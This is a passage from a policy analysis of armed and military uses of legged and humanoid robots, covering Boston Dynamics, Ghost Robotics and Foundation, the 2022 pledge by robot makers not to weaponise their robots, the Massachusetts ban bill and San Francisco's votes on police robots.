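Three episodes in 2021 tested the policy. In February, the art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Spot and let internet users drive it around a mock gallery and shoot at the art. The group argued that armies would probably use Spot or robots like it. The Daily Dot reported that Boston Dynamics learned of the plan beforehand and tried to persuade MSCHF to give the robot an arm with a paintbrush instead. According to MSCHF, the company also offered two free Spots if it removed the gun. The Art Newspaper's *Artist collective strap paintball gun to robot dog to warn public* quotes the group's reply that the offer "just made us want to do this even more".

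The company then publicly condemned the project for portraying its technology in a way that promotes violence. It also warned that the event might void the warranty, which would end the robot's updates. The event went ahead anyway, and Spot was malfunctioning by the end, according to The Conversation's *Is Spot a good dog*. MSCHF had claimed in advance that every Spot contains a "backdoor override", but a malfunction does not establish that Boston Dynamics used one. The episode suggests that the contract is a weak deterrent, since the company knew about the plan and who the customer was and still did not prevent the event.

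The New York police used Spot without a weapon. Videos of the robot entering a public housing project caused an outcry, and the department cut short its $94,000 contract, according to Gizmodo's *Boston Dynamics Promises Not to Make a Robocop*. Critics objected to the robot's cost and its use in surveillance. The pressure came from residents, while Boston Dynamics continued to do business with the department. The company told Bloomberg that the police later reinstated the programme and bought two Spots. Its current terms require public safety customers to prepare a communications strategy and review it with the company. These terms and the published use policy might make residents less surprised than New Yorkers were, but they do not give residents a say in whether the police buy a robot.

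The French army's use of Spot came closest to what the contract forbids. On 30 and 31 March 2021, the Saint-Cyr Coëtquidan military academy tested several robots in mock combat. Students captured a crossroads, defended a position by day and night, and fought in an urban setting, running each scenario with and without robots. Spot apparently served as a scout. Overt Defense's *French Army Tests Robots in Combat Scenarios* (2021) lists the other machines, including a robot with a shield to protect advancing troops and a remote-controlled tracked vehicle with an automatic cannon.

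The robots slowed the soldiers down, and Spot's battery ran out during one training exercise. But one participant said he had "died" in the urban scenario without robots and survived when a robot scouted ahead. This is an anecdote, but it illustrates why an army would want an unarmed Spot.

Boston Dynamics had not known about the exercise, for which a European distributor, Shark Robotics, had supplied the robot. "We're learning about it as you are," Michael Perry, the company's vice president of business development, said in The Verge's *The French army is testing Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot*. The company did know that the French military was using its robots. Perry considered it "perfectly valid" for armies to use robots to keep people out of danger, but said the company was still evaluating whether to prohibit unarmed deployments by military customers and needed to understand whether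 robots at the front were actively helping to harm people.

The company had answered part of that question by the time of the 2022 letter. Its post committed it to working with police, fire brigades and "military or government agencies charged with keeping the public safe". Its examples were gas detection, unexploded bombs, suspicious packages, search and rescue, and similar hazards. They did not include scouting ahead of an attack, and neither the current terms nor the principles contain a specific rule on it.

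### Can an unarmed robot do harm?

The Verge called the distinction between scouting and harming "flimsy" when the scouting prepares for an attack. Vice's *Robot Dog Maker Boston Dynamics Pledges Not to Let Its Robots Kill* made the same criticism in 2022, citing the French exercise as evidence that an unarmed robot can still help kill people. Gizmodo raised the possibility that police might shoot an innocent man after Spot opens his front door, or that Spot might hand out ammunition to infantry.

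When asked whether particular police uses would break its commitment, Boston Dynamics did not answer directly. It referred Gizmodo to its post and told Vice that it had promised not to weaponise any of its robots, "period". Its main defence is that Spot keeps people away from danger.

This defence is convincing for a suspected bomb, but less so for a raid or a battle, where protecting one side may put the other at greater risk. The company can fairly reply that better information also prevents mistakes, since officers who can see that a suspect is unarmed have less reason to shoot. Whether Spot reduces harm overall would then depend on the conduct of the police force or army using it, which a weapons clause does not control.

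Gizmodo suggested that the company refuse police and military customers. That would be much easier to enforce than a rule about how they use the robot, since the company would only need to know who the buyer was, but it would also deny the robot to bomb squads. In The Star, Ryan Calo, a specialist in robotics law at the University of Washington, favoured police using robots only in situations that a written policy specifies in advance. Beryl Lipton of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wanted laws and local oversight, because the public "can't really rely on the goodwill of a particular company".

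### Immigration enforcement and a new chief executive

These questions returned in 2026 with a politically sensitive customer, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). On 27 August, ICE published a plan to spend between $1 million and $2 million on Spots and accessories. *ICE Plans to Spends Millions on Boston Dynamics Dog Robots* (Cox, 2026) first reported the plan, which listed remote inspection and hazard assessment as uses for the robots. *ICE wants a fleet of Boston Dynamics robot dogs* (Popa, 2026) reported that the agency did not intend to invite competing bids and had named Fort Benning, an army base in Georgia, as the place where the contract would be carried out. By 29 September, ICE had a contract to use Spot in hazardous places such as border tunnels, according to *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026).

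Searching a tunnel fits the company's rules. Critics were more worried about what else ICE might do with a robot that has cameras and can open doors. Boston Dynamics replied that its terms strictly prohibit weaponisation but did not respond to questions about the consequences of a violation, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026).

Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considered what would happen if agents used the robots to corral migrants. In FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*, he argued that the practical checks would be the operator, the network settings chosen by the government, and courts or public pressure afterwards, "not a vendor override". The terms of sale support most of his argument. If ICE bought its robots on the standard terms, corralling people could count as intimidation, which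 would allow the company to disable the robots. But Boston Dynamics could not inspect the robots or take them back, and it would probably learn of the abuse only afterwards.

Robert Playter stepped down as chief executive of Boston Dynamics in February 2026, and Rohit Prasad, who had led work on Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, succeeded him on 7 October. Prasad had previously spent nearly 14 years at Raytheon BBN Technologies, part of an American arms company, working on machine-learning research for government and commercial customers, according to The Pioneer's *Indian-origin AI executive Rohit Prasad named Boston Dynamics CEO* (2026). His appointment was about commercial growth. *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout, an Ex-Amazon AI Chief Will Now* (Pearl, 2026) describes a company trying to move from viral videos to mass production, and quotes Prasad on "Physical AI", meaning AI that controls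 machines.

There has been no sign of a new weapons policy since he took over. The existing contracts would not prevent one, because they restrict customers rather than Boston Dynamics. The company can publish different terms for future sales or agree in writing to amend an existing contract, and a defence ministry with a large enough order could ask it to do so.

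## Companies that sell to armed forces: Ghost Robotics and Foundation

Unlike Boston Dynamics, Ghost Robotics of Philadelphia lets its military customers decide whether to put a weapon on its quadruped, the Vision 60. Foundation, a San Francisco start-up, is developing a humanoid, the Phantom, that it hopes will one day fight.

Gavin Kenneally and Avik De founded Ghost Robotics in 2015 after building legged robots as doctoral students at the University of Pennsylvania. Jiren Parikh, who became its chief executive, suggested selling to the military. In the interview *Meet Ghost Robotics, the Boston Dynamics of combat bots* (Digital Trends, 2020), he recalled refusing to build another Boston Dynamics robot because "we're going to get our lunch eaten". The founders agreed because the Air Force, Navy and Army had paid for much of their doctoral work.

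### The rifle shown in October 2021

In the same interview, Parikh said that killer robots were not on the company's road map and that no government had asked to use its robots for weapons. The uses he described were guarding bases, disposing of bombs and identifying threats. About a year later, Ghost Robotics displayed a quadruped carrying a sniper rifle at the annual meeting of the Association of the United States Army in Washington.

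SWORD International, a gun maker in Nevada, built the weapon, which it called the Special Purpose Unmanned Rifle and which had a stated range of 1,200 metres. In *Robot Dogs Now Have Assault Rifles Mounted On Their Backs*, The War Zone said it believed this was the first real weapon on a Ghost Robotics robot. Popular Science's *Ghost Robotics now makes a lethal robot dog* reports that the display listed "lethality" among the robot's uses, alongside reconnaissance and bomb disposal. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Robotic Rifle* reports that SWORD presented the rifle as a joint product with Ghost Robotics for military use only.

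Parikh denied that the armed robot was an autonomous weapon. "There is a human controlling the weapon, there is no autonomy or AI," he said in *US military may get a dog-like robot armed with a sniper rifle* (2021). The company told Popular Science that a person had to operate both the robot and the rifle, and that the robot could only avoid obstacles and follow waypoints on its own.

The assurance applied only to the version on display. The War Zone pointed out that sights that could detect and lock on to a target, leaving a person to approve the shot, were already on the open market. A customer or weapons company could therefore add more automation later without Ghost Robotics changing its policy.

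Parikh also complained that people had singled out his robot when other armed vehicles, on wheels and tracks, were at the same show. He blamed decades of science fiction films and the robot's resemblance to an animal. His complaint was reasonable, since small armed ground robots were not new.

The display also angered Daniel Koditschek, the Pennsylvania professor whose laboratory had produced the underlying technology. In a 2021 open letter, he demanded that Ghost Robotics remove his laboratory's name from its website and advertising, and wrote that the company's work "corrupts the very aims and nature of robotics research". He has since softened, and said in 34th Street Magazine's *In the GRASP of Death* (2026) that he was "quite comfortable" with the company's position because a robot maker, like a car company, cannot direct what the military does with its machines. That comparison fits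 an unarmed Vision 60 better than one that its maker exhibits with a rifle. The Defense Department has provided about 85% of Koditschek's research funding over his career.

### Leaving the payload to the government

Parikh died in March 2022, and Kenneally succeeded him. "The robot is a tool," he told The Washington Times (2022), which reported that the robot's payload could include weapons, sensors or aerial drones. In a written statement to 34th Street Magazine four years later, he said that supporting American and allied governments "may mean weaponized payloads on the robots", to keep service members out of harm's way. When the magazine asked about ethical commitments, he said that the company always complied with government rules and that the robot's chain of command starts and ends with people.

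In *Robots in the Real World*, Ghost Robotics argues that in a democracy the elected government, not individual companies, should decide how armed forces use robots. It points to the State Department's control over which countries can buy advanced American technology, and to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Ghost Robotics did not sign the robot makers' 2022 letter, which it criticises for never defining "general purpose".

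Under this policy, the company makes very few commitments of its own. The Pentagon's 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 requires that people be able to exercise appropriate levels of judgement over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons. Kenneally's remark about the chain of command does not rule them out either, because a human commander can order the use of an autonomous weapon. If the Pentagon wanted an autonomous Vision 60 and followed its own procedures, the published policy would not prevent it.

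Ghost Robotics makes some political judgements itself. Kenneally told The Washington Times that the company sold only to the United States and its allies, but he also said there were no restrictions on shipping the robots anywhere. If he was right about the rules at the time, the company chose to limit its sales.

### Customers, prices and owners

Most Vision 60s do unarmed work. In June 2023, Kenneally told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that the robots patrolled the perimeters of eight Air Force bases. They could carry 22 pounds (10 kg) of equipment, cover up to six miles and recharge themselves at a wireless dock. He proposed using them on the Mexican border to detect drugs and to find migrants at risk of dying from heat. His prepared statement, *Kenneally Testimony* (2023), does not mention weapons, although the company had exhibited one less than two years earlier.

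Sales have grown, but the company is still small. It had shipped more than 200 robots by May 2022. In August 2026 the Reuters journalist Michael Martina reported a total of about 1,000, mostly for surveillance and search by military and government customers, at prices of $165,000 or more. At $165,000 each, total sales since 2015 would be only about $165 million.

Martina and 34th Street Magazine both name the Naval Special Warfare Command, which oversees the Navy SEALs, as Ghost Robotics' first customer. The company's own timeline, in *Robots Are Only Useful If They Live Up To Their Potential*, mentions only a sale to an Army special operations command by 2018. Either way, special forces were among the earliest buyers.

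In July 2024 LIG Nex1, the South Korean arms maker that later agreed to set up a centre with KAIST, bought a 60% stake in Ghost Robotics for $240 million. The press release valued the whole company at $400 million (Ghost Robotics, 2024). Houlihan Lokey, the bank that advised the seller, lists a Korean private equity firm as a second buyer. LIG Nex1 had the manufacturing experience that Ghost Robotics needed. Ghost Robotics switched from Chinese to South Korean motors at about that time, but Kenneally told Martina that Chinese magnets and some metal parts were still difficult to replace.

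### Tests of armed Vision 60s

Since 2021 the US armed forces have tried out several armed versions of Ghost Robotics' Vision 60. In July 2023 the Army told Roaten (2023), of the defence publication Janes, that it was exploring arming the robot with an infantry rifle. The following year, Marine special forces tested two armed Vision 60s that could engage targets autonomously. According to Heise's *U.S. Marines test autonomous robot dog with weapon system*, the Marines did not want to use that function.

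The Army also hoped that an armed quadruped could shoot down small drones. The War Zone's *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones* describes a demonstration for that purpose at Fort Drum, New York, in August 2024. *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024) reports that in September the Army took an armed Vision 60 to an exercise in Saudi Arabia, where the robot fired at several stationary ground targets. Its turret appeared to be the "artificial intelligence-enabled" one from Fort Drum, so the Army had apparently added AI three years after Parikh gave an assurance that there was none.

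Tests against stationary targets show little about how such a robot would perform in combat, and they have not yet led to large orders. In December 2025 Kenneally told Janes that the US military still had no formal requirement for quadrupeds of this kind. Such a requirement normally comes before a major purchase. He expected new Army funding in 2026. Some customers had bought a robotic arm for breaching and bomb disposal.

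Ghost Robotics has advertised lethal uses itself, so it cannot attribute them entirely to its customers. Poulson reports in *Philly weaponized robotics firm is in hiding* that, about four months after the announcement of the sale to LIG Nex1, the company published a promotional video in which an armed Vision 60 kills two enemy fighters. It has also advertised itself as the exclusive American reseller of the Rooster, an Israeli drone, according to Poulson's article *A Philadelphia company's obscured support for killing Palestinians with autonomous flying bombs*. Advertising for the drone now offers it with a 300-gram explosive payload, though this does not establish that Ghost Robotics has sold that version.

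### Foundation's contracts and its trials in Ukraine

Foundation Future Industries, known as Foundation, dates from 2024. Its founders, according to Campbell's *March of the Machines* (2026), are Sankaet Pathak, the chief executive, and Mike LeBlanc, a Marine Corps veteran. The company claims to be the only American firm developing humanoids specifically for a broad range of defence uses, according to a June 2026 BBC report reprinted by Hiru News as *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield*. These uses include collecting supplies, recovering casualties and what Pathak calls "frontline weaponisation".

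The Pentagon is paying Foundation $24 million to find out whether humanoid robots are useful to it, and has not ordered a robot force. eWeek's *Trump-Linked Startup Tests Humanoid Robots for Future Military Missions* describes research contracts with the Army, Navy and Air Force to evaluate possible uses, including logistics. Pathak told the BBC that in the American pilot the robots handle weapons but do not fire them. Other reports of the money can give the wrong impression. Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* describes a contract to test robots "designed to breach enemy sites", and Tangermann (2026), in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*, presents it as a deal to develop robot soldiers.

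In February 2026 Foundation sent two Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine to test them in logistics and reconnaissance, according to The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son*. The company called this the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre. The Next Web's *A startup with Eric Trump as adviser is testing humanoid robots* adds that the US government backed the trials, which focused on logistics in hazardous areas. By June, Pathak was telling the BBC that the testing also included weaponisation, but Hiru News gives no details.

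### What the Phantom can do, and what Foundation promises

Pathak's timetable is short for a robot that is still far from being a weapon. In April 2026 he told Semafor that he wanted to "validate this year and scale next year" (*Pentagon taps humanoid robot startups*). By July the company was forecasting that humanoids might become weapons by 2027, according to Euronews' *When could humanoid robots go to war?* (2026).

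| | Shown or reported so far | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| Number of robots | About ten in September 2026, according to Tangermann | At least 40,000 a year by the end of 2027, according to Hiru News |
| Power | The BBC's reporter saw an MK-1 with no battery | About six hours of running time for the MK-2 |
| Falls and weather | The MK-1 cannot get up after a fall and is not waterproof | The MK-2 will do both |
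| Hands | Weak, with no proper wrists | Wrists that help the robot fire weapons |
| Load | 44 pounds (20 kg), according to eWeek | Twice as much |

The robot in San Francisco had no battery, and a robot on a power cable could hardly fetch supplies across a battlefield in Ukraine. The units sent there may have been different. eWeek writes only that the MK-1's battery life is too short for extended deployments.

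Independent observers have seen the Phantom do fairly simple things. The BBC's reporter saw it walk and watched it handle children's blocks to collect training data. In *Humanoid robots headed to war hands on with Phantom MK1*, Orrall steered one with a virtual-reality headset and saw it walk, punch and fall over.

Going from ten robots to 40,000 a year by the end of 2027 would be extremely fast for any manufacturer. Pathak has warned against automating production too early. In *Terminator?*, Koetsier quotes him as expecting assembly to remain "pretty manual" for at least another year. Pathak hopes to eventually bring the cost of each robot below $20,000. The Next Web reports that Foundation is seeking $500 million from investors at a valuation above $3 billion, more than seven times the value of Ghost Robotics in 2024.

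Specialists doubt that the hardware is the only problem. Dean Fankhauser of Robozaps, which advises on humanoids, told the BBC that commercial humanoids can barely manage warehouse packing and that quadrupeds cross terrain faster and more efficiently. Robert Griffin of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition sees value in humanoids that reduce the risk to soldiers, but said that autonomous machines cannot yet handle open-ended uncertainty. A company spun out of the institute supplied part of Foundation's core technology.

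### Other makers of humanoids

Foundation is unusually open about weapons, but other humanoid makers have not necessarily ruled out military customers. Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, signed the 2022 letter promising not to weaponise its general-purpose robots or support others in doing so. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots noted at the time that the letter does not exclude working with armed forces. Agility could therefore still supply them with unarmed robots.

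*6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech* (Ventresca, 2022) reports that Tesla, which had unveiled its Optimus prototype the week before, did not sign the pledge. That does not mean Tesla has a policy in favour of arming Optimus. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had signed the 2017 founders' letter, but only as an individual.

Exyn Technologies, a drone company from the same Pennsylvania laboratory as Ghost Robotics, used to state on its website that it did not support weaponising its autonomous systems. In 2025 it began exploring defence work, for which it created a subsidiary. 34th Street Magazine found that by 29 March 2026 the page with the statement was no longer accessible. An Exyn executive told the magazine that the policy was functionally unchanged and that the company was not pursuing weapons.

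### Would armed robots spare lives?

Both companies' main argument is that a robot can go where a soldier might die. Japan's Self-Defense Force used Ghost Robotics' robots to scout evacuation routes after the 2024 Noto earthquake, and Canadian Nuclear Laboratories fitted one with a radiation sensor. But these robots were unarmed, and Boston Dynamics makes the same argument for Spot while forbidding weapons. The argument supports adding a rifle only when a soldier would otherwise have to shoot from a dangerous position. Parikh's example was a sniper who stays hidden while the robot climbs to a firing point. That benefit is plausible, but the published results of the Army's tests do not yet demonstrate it.

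Pathak adds that armed humanoids could spare civilians, because an army that now bombs a building could instead send robots inside to go directly to the target. This would be a large gain if the robots could tell people apart, but Griffin told the BBC that soldiers have fooled AI systems by somersaulting or putting cardboard boxes over their heads. A system that misses a person under a box is unlikely to reliably tell a gunman from a frightened resident. Pathak's argument also assumes that the army would otherwise have bombed the building. If it would have held back, sending in armed robots puts the people inside in more danger.

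Human control is also harder in the building example. Pathak has argued that the first robot through the door must be "first body and deadly", because enemies will not expose themselves to a docile one. He told the BBC that people should approve lethal force, but he makes an exception where firing autonomously might prevent a catastrophe, and he sees other scenarios in which human authorisation is less critical. A Phantom that fired without human approval in those cases would be an autonomous weapon. Pathak's position is more permissive than Parikh's was in 2021.

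His largest claim is that the United States would deter many wars if it could demonstrate 100,000 working robots. TechCentral.ie reports the common objection that robots could instead make military action more likely by lowering its perceived risks. The outcome would depend partly on whether the other side has such robots too.

Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the Stop Killer Robots coalition, finds the humanoid form "extra worrying". She told the BBC that as people get used to friendly humanoids in civilian life, they may misjudge the danger of an armed one.

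### Can the companies leave the decision to elected governments?

Ghost Robotics' argument about democracy is somewhat persuasive. Voters can remove a government but not a chief executive, and a company that refuses lawful military work is in effect making defence policy. Koditschek, who says he is horrified by the use of robots in war, also believes that the "voice of democracy" will have to be decisive.

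The argument depends on the government's own restraints. 34th Street Magazine reports that the Trump administration has cut the staff of the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm by almost 90%, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. After these changes, a company that relies on official rules to keep its products within ethical limits has less to rely on. Ghost Robotics also tries to influence those rules. It hired Washington lobbyists in April 2022 and promises on its website to help shape policy. Lobbying is legal and often useful to legislators, but it makes the company a participant in decisions that it says belong to the government.

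Foreign sales are harder to fit into the argument. According to Poulson, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported in early 2024 that Israel's army had bought at least four Vision 60s. 34th Street Magazine describes a 2023 Israeli television segment that showed Vision 60s firing assault rifles. It also reports that the robots now operate in Gaza, where they have carried Rooster drones. American voters do not elect the government that commands those robots, and Palestinians in Gaza cannot vote in either country. The US government can influence such sales through export policy, but it cannot supervise each use of the robots.

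After months of protests by local opponents of these sales, Ghost Robotics left its premises at the university's Pennovation Center in January 2025 and did not publish its new address, according to Poulson. Vandals had also attacked the headquarters and Kenneally's home. The campaign led the company to move but did not stop its business.

Foundation raises a different doubt about accountability, because Eric Trump, the president's son, is an investor and its chief strategy adviser. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the company's Pentagon contracts "corruption in plain sight", The Next Web reports. His role alone does not show that he influenced the awards. But the case for leaving decisions to the government assumes that officials can judge a supplier's product independently, and a family connection to the president gives the public reason to doubt that they can.

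Foundation has also pitched its robots for use beyond the battlefield. Semafor reported in April that the company planned front-line deployments where civilians are out of reach. By August, it had presented its robots to the Department of Homeland Security for patrols on the Mexican border, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border*. No contract was imminent. Most people a border robot met would be civilians, so the assurance that civilians are out of reach would not apply there.

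### Rivals who will not abstain

Pathak thinks it is dangerous that more American firms have not followed Foundation, because China is pursuing the same technology. This argument is premature for humanoids. Fankhauser told the BBC it was "fanciful" to expect China to fight effectively with them if a war over Taiwan broke out today, though he thought that might change in five or ten years.

The argument is stronger for quadrupeds, since Chinese state television has shown armed ones on exercises, but the American disadvantage is mainly in manufacturing. Unitree sold more than 18,000 quadrupeds in 2025, according to Martina, while Ghost Robotics has shipped about 1,000 in total. Kenneally himself describes the contest as one between private American companies and a coordinated Chinese national strategy. More American firms willing to arm their robots would not close the manufacturing gap unless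 they could also build them cheaply and in large numbers.

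## The 2022 letter against arming general-purpose robots, and the Massachusetts bill

On 6 October 2022, a year after Ghost Robotics exhibited its quadruped with a sniper rifle, six other robotics companies promised in an open letter not to arm their robots. None of the researchers' statements of 2014 to 2018 had ruled out armed robots that fire on a person's command. The companies' letter covered these too, by including robots that are "remotely or autonomously operated". The companies conceded that their promise alone could not solve the problem and called on policymakers to prohibit misuse. Both chambers of the Massachusetts legislature voted for such a ban in 2026, though in different bills.

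### The six companies and their reasons

Boston Dynamics led the group. Agility Robotics makes the humanoid Digit, while ANYbotics, of Switzerland, and Unitree, of China, make quadrupeds. Clearpath Robotics had already promised in 2014 not to build weapons that remove humans from the decision to kill. Open Robotics writes the free Robot Operating System (ROS), which many laboratories and companies build on. Its software is therefore used in far more machines than any one manufacturer makes, but it has much less control over them than a manufacturer has over its own.

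In the letter, which appears in full in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*, the companies blamed "a small number of people" for publicising makeshift attempts to arm commercial robots. Robert Playter, then chief executive of Boston Dynamics, told Axios that society would accept the technology only if the public could trust it. The companies had a commercial reason to worry, since they hoped to sell robots as co-workers and home companions.

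The talks behind the letter began before those "recent months" of public concern. Open Robotics says the signatories debated for about a year, so they started around the time Ghost Robotics displayed its rifle. Neither Open Robotics nor the letter mentions that display, and the letter's only complaint is about individuals with improvised weapons.

### Four promises

The signatories made four commitments:

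- They will not arm their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software they develop for advanced robotics.
- They will not support others who do so.
- They will carefully review customers' intended uses "when possible".
- They will explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

The companies' promise not to arm their own robots is the firmest, because keeping it depends on nobody else. Their promise not to support others in doing so is vaguer, because the letter does not define "support". A company that designs a gun mount for a customer clearly breaks this promise, but it is unclear whether a company breaks it by repairing a robot it knows to be armed, or by selling more unarmed robots to an army that has armed earlier ones.

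The companies also asked more of the rest of the industry than they themselves promised. They called on others not to "build, authorize, support, or enable the attachment of weaponry", but their own pledge does not include "authorize" or "enable". The difference may be accidental, but it matters for a mobile robot platform, because standard mounting rails and a power port arguably enable a buyer to attach almost anything.

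The pledge requires a review of customers only "when possible", which excuses a company that never meets them. Boston Dynamics can question a police force that orders from it directly, but it did not know about the French military exercise of 2021 because a distributor had supplied the robot. Reviews can achieve less as robots get cheaper and pass through more dealers. Open Robotics cannot review most of its users, since anyone can download ROS. It admits that its permissive licences make it "difficult, if not impossible" to keep its software out of weapons. It can therefore only refuse to help directly with expertise or labour, which it says has been its policy from the start.

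The commitment to explore technical safeguards is the weakest, because a company can explore an idea and then abandon it. A safeguard would also have to detect a self-contained gun that never communicates with the robot. A robot might detect the gun's weight or recoil, but a heavy camera and a rough floor could produce similar sensor readings.

### Robots and customers outside the pledge

The pledge covers only "advanced-mobility general-purpose" robots. The letter does not define the term, though it describes the robots as adaptable and able to reach places that earlier machines could not. A signatory could therefore design a separate military robot with a built-in gun, sell it only to armed forces and argue that it was not "general-purpose". It is also unclear whether a simple wheeled platform has "advanced mobility", which matters most for Clearpath.

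The companies also wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that nations and their agencies use for defence and law enforcement. But their own promise has no exception for government customers.

The extent of that concession depends on what the companies meant by "existing". Armed drones existed in October 2022, but so did Ghost Robotics' quadruped with a rifle, at least as an exhibit. In 2016, according to the ACLU of Florida, police in Dallas had also attached explosives to a wheeled bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill a gunman during a mass shooting. The companies did not say whether they accepted that use.

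### The criticism and the companies' answers

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots pointed out that signatories of the letter could still work with armed forces. Vice noted that an unarmed scout robot can help soldiers kill, and Ghost Robotics said that nobody had defined "general purpose". Boston Dynamics told Vice in reply that it would not arm any of its robots.

That answer addresses the definition, at least for one company, but not scouting. Boston Dynamics and Clearpath both had military customers when they signed, so they would probably not have signed a letter that ruled out all military work. The narrower text gained more signatures, including a Chinese manufacturer's, but it did not address the most likely buyers of armed robots.

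A more basic weakness is that nobody is responsible for checking compliance. The letter sets no deadline for the safeguards and does not require companies to publish the number of customers they have turned away or to answer for a breach. The researchers' 2018 pledge had the same weakness. Outsiders have to rely on what companies disclose and journalists discover. Other people have since mounted guns on robots made by Unitree, one of the signatories, which is the hardest test so far of what a signatory is obliged to do after a sale.

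Boston Dynamics forbids customers to arm Spot, but that ban is older than the letter. The trade publication The Robot Report gave the six signatories an innovation award for the pledge (Wessling, 2025, *Experts support Massachusetts bill to ban weaponized robots*), but the award recognised the promise and is not evidence that the companies kept it. The effect of the letter's appeal to policymakers is much easier to trace, mostly in Massachusetts, Boston Dynamics' home state.

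### From the letter to a bill

In 2023 Representative Lindsay Sabadosa and Senator Michael Moore filed a bill in the Massachusetts legislature to ban armed robots. Boston Dynamics told The Robot Report that it had helped develop the bill and had recently led six companies in calling for such rules. The American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts also supported the bill, arguing that it would protect the public and bring "stability and predictability" to a new market.

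Young, in *Mass. House approves 'weaponized' drone bill*, reports that legislators had filed similar bills in every session since 2017, five years before the letter. The companies added industry support, which legislators do not always have when they regulate a local business. MassRobotics, a robotics organisation in the state, testified for the bill in November 2023 alongside Boston Dynamics and the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International, a trade body. All three returned for another hearing in July 2025.

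At that hearing Kelly Peterson, a lawyer for Boston Dynamics, mentioned online videos of machine guns on robot dogs and the sale of robots with flamethrowers. The company has an obvious interest in such a law. It already refuses to sell armed robots, so the ban would have little effect on its business. It now has to use contracts to stop customers from arming its robots, and those contracts do not bind second-hand owners. The law would penalize both customers and second-hand owners who broke the rule.

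### What the bill prohibits

The House passed its version, H.5444, on 20 May 2026. The bill, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), avoids the letter's disputed terms. It defines a "robotic device" as any device that can move, navigate or fly and that operates at a distance from its operator, on command or in response to sensor data. This covers walking robots, tracked robots and small drones, whether or not they are general-purpose.

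H.5444 defines a "weapon" as any device designed to kill, injure, incapacitate or threaten people, such as firearms, chemical agents or irritants, kinetic impact projectiles, weaponised lasers and explosives. An earlier draft, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (2025), also listed flamethrowers. H.5444 does not, although Boston Dynamics had used them as an example of the problem. The list is not exhaustive, so a prosecutor could still argue that a flamethrower is a weapon, but a seller could reply that it is designed to burn weeds.

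The Massachusetts bill bars anyone from knowingly manufacturing, modifying, selling, transferring, possessing or operating a robot with a weapon on it. A first offence carries two and a half to five years in state prison, or 18 months to two and a half years in a county jail (house of correction). A judge cannot suspend the sentence or reduce it below 18 months, and the offender must serve those 18 months before becoming eligible for parole. A second offence carries five to seven years, and a fourth carries ten to fifteen.

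These penalties are severe for an offence that need not involve any harm. A person who fixed a can of pepper spray to a toy drone would face the same mandatory minimum as one who mounted a machine gun on a quadruped. In the House debate, Representative Michael Day cited two cases from other states in support of the ban. A man in Tennessee had prepared to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb, and a teenager in Arizona had planned to explode one at a pride parade. Existing law already applied to both, but the bill would let police act earlier, when someone has an armed robot, even if they cannot yet prove that the person plans to use it.

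The bill also prohibits knowingly using any robot, armed or not, to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone, or physically restrain someone or try to. A first offence carries up to two and a half years in a house of correction, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. Individuals can also sue over any violation of the act for damages or a court order, and a defendant who loses must pay the plaintiff's legal fees.

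This second group of prohibitions applies to officials as well as private citizens. Under it, the police in Hyannis, Massachusetts, who used a Spot to corner an armed man would have had to show that blocking his way was not an attempt at physical restraint. The exemption for police weapons, discussed below, does not cover restraint, so it would not have helped them.

### Exemptions for the military and for testing

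The bill exempts the Defense Department and the Massachusetts National Guard entirely. It also exempts a "defense industrial company", a term it does not define, for robots within the scope of the company's contract with the department. For other armed robots, the company needs a waiver from the state's attorney general. A Massachusetts company would therefore need a waiver to build an armed quadruped for an allied government, unless the order came through a Defense Department contract.

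The attorney general can also grant waivers for education or entertainment, and for technology that detects or prevents unauthorised weaponisation. The waiver for detection technology supports the letter's promise to explore safeguards, since engineers may have to mount a rifle on a robot to test whether it can detect the weapon.

Other federal agencies do not appear among the exemptions. Joyce (2026) reports in *ICE Plans To Buy Massachusetts-Made Robot Dogs For Immigration Raids* that Immigration and Customs Enforcement wants its Spots for raids. An unarmed Spot would not break the ban on weapons, but if agents in Massachusetts used one to pin someone down, the ban on restraint would apply on its face. Enforcing that ban could be difficult because the US Constitution limits a state's power to prosecute federal officers for carrying out their duties.

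### San Francisco's two votes on police robots

The treatment of local police is the most contested part of such laws, and it became an issue in San Francisco less than two months after the companies published their letter. Symon (2022) explains in *SF Board of Supervisors Reverses Ruling On Police Using Robots* that a California law, AB 481, requires police forces to list their military equipment and its uses. The city's police owned remote-controlled robots and wanted permission to use them to kill in extreme cases. According to Newser (2022), they had no plans to fit the robots with guns but wanted to be able to send one in with explosives, as the Dallas police had done.

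On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors approved the policy 8 to 3. In *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the police chief, William Scott, called lethal use of a robot a "last resort option" at a time of mass violence. A gunman who has already killed several people may shoot the next officer who enters, and a robot can go in instead.

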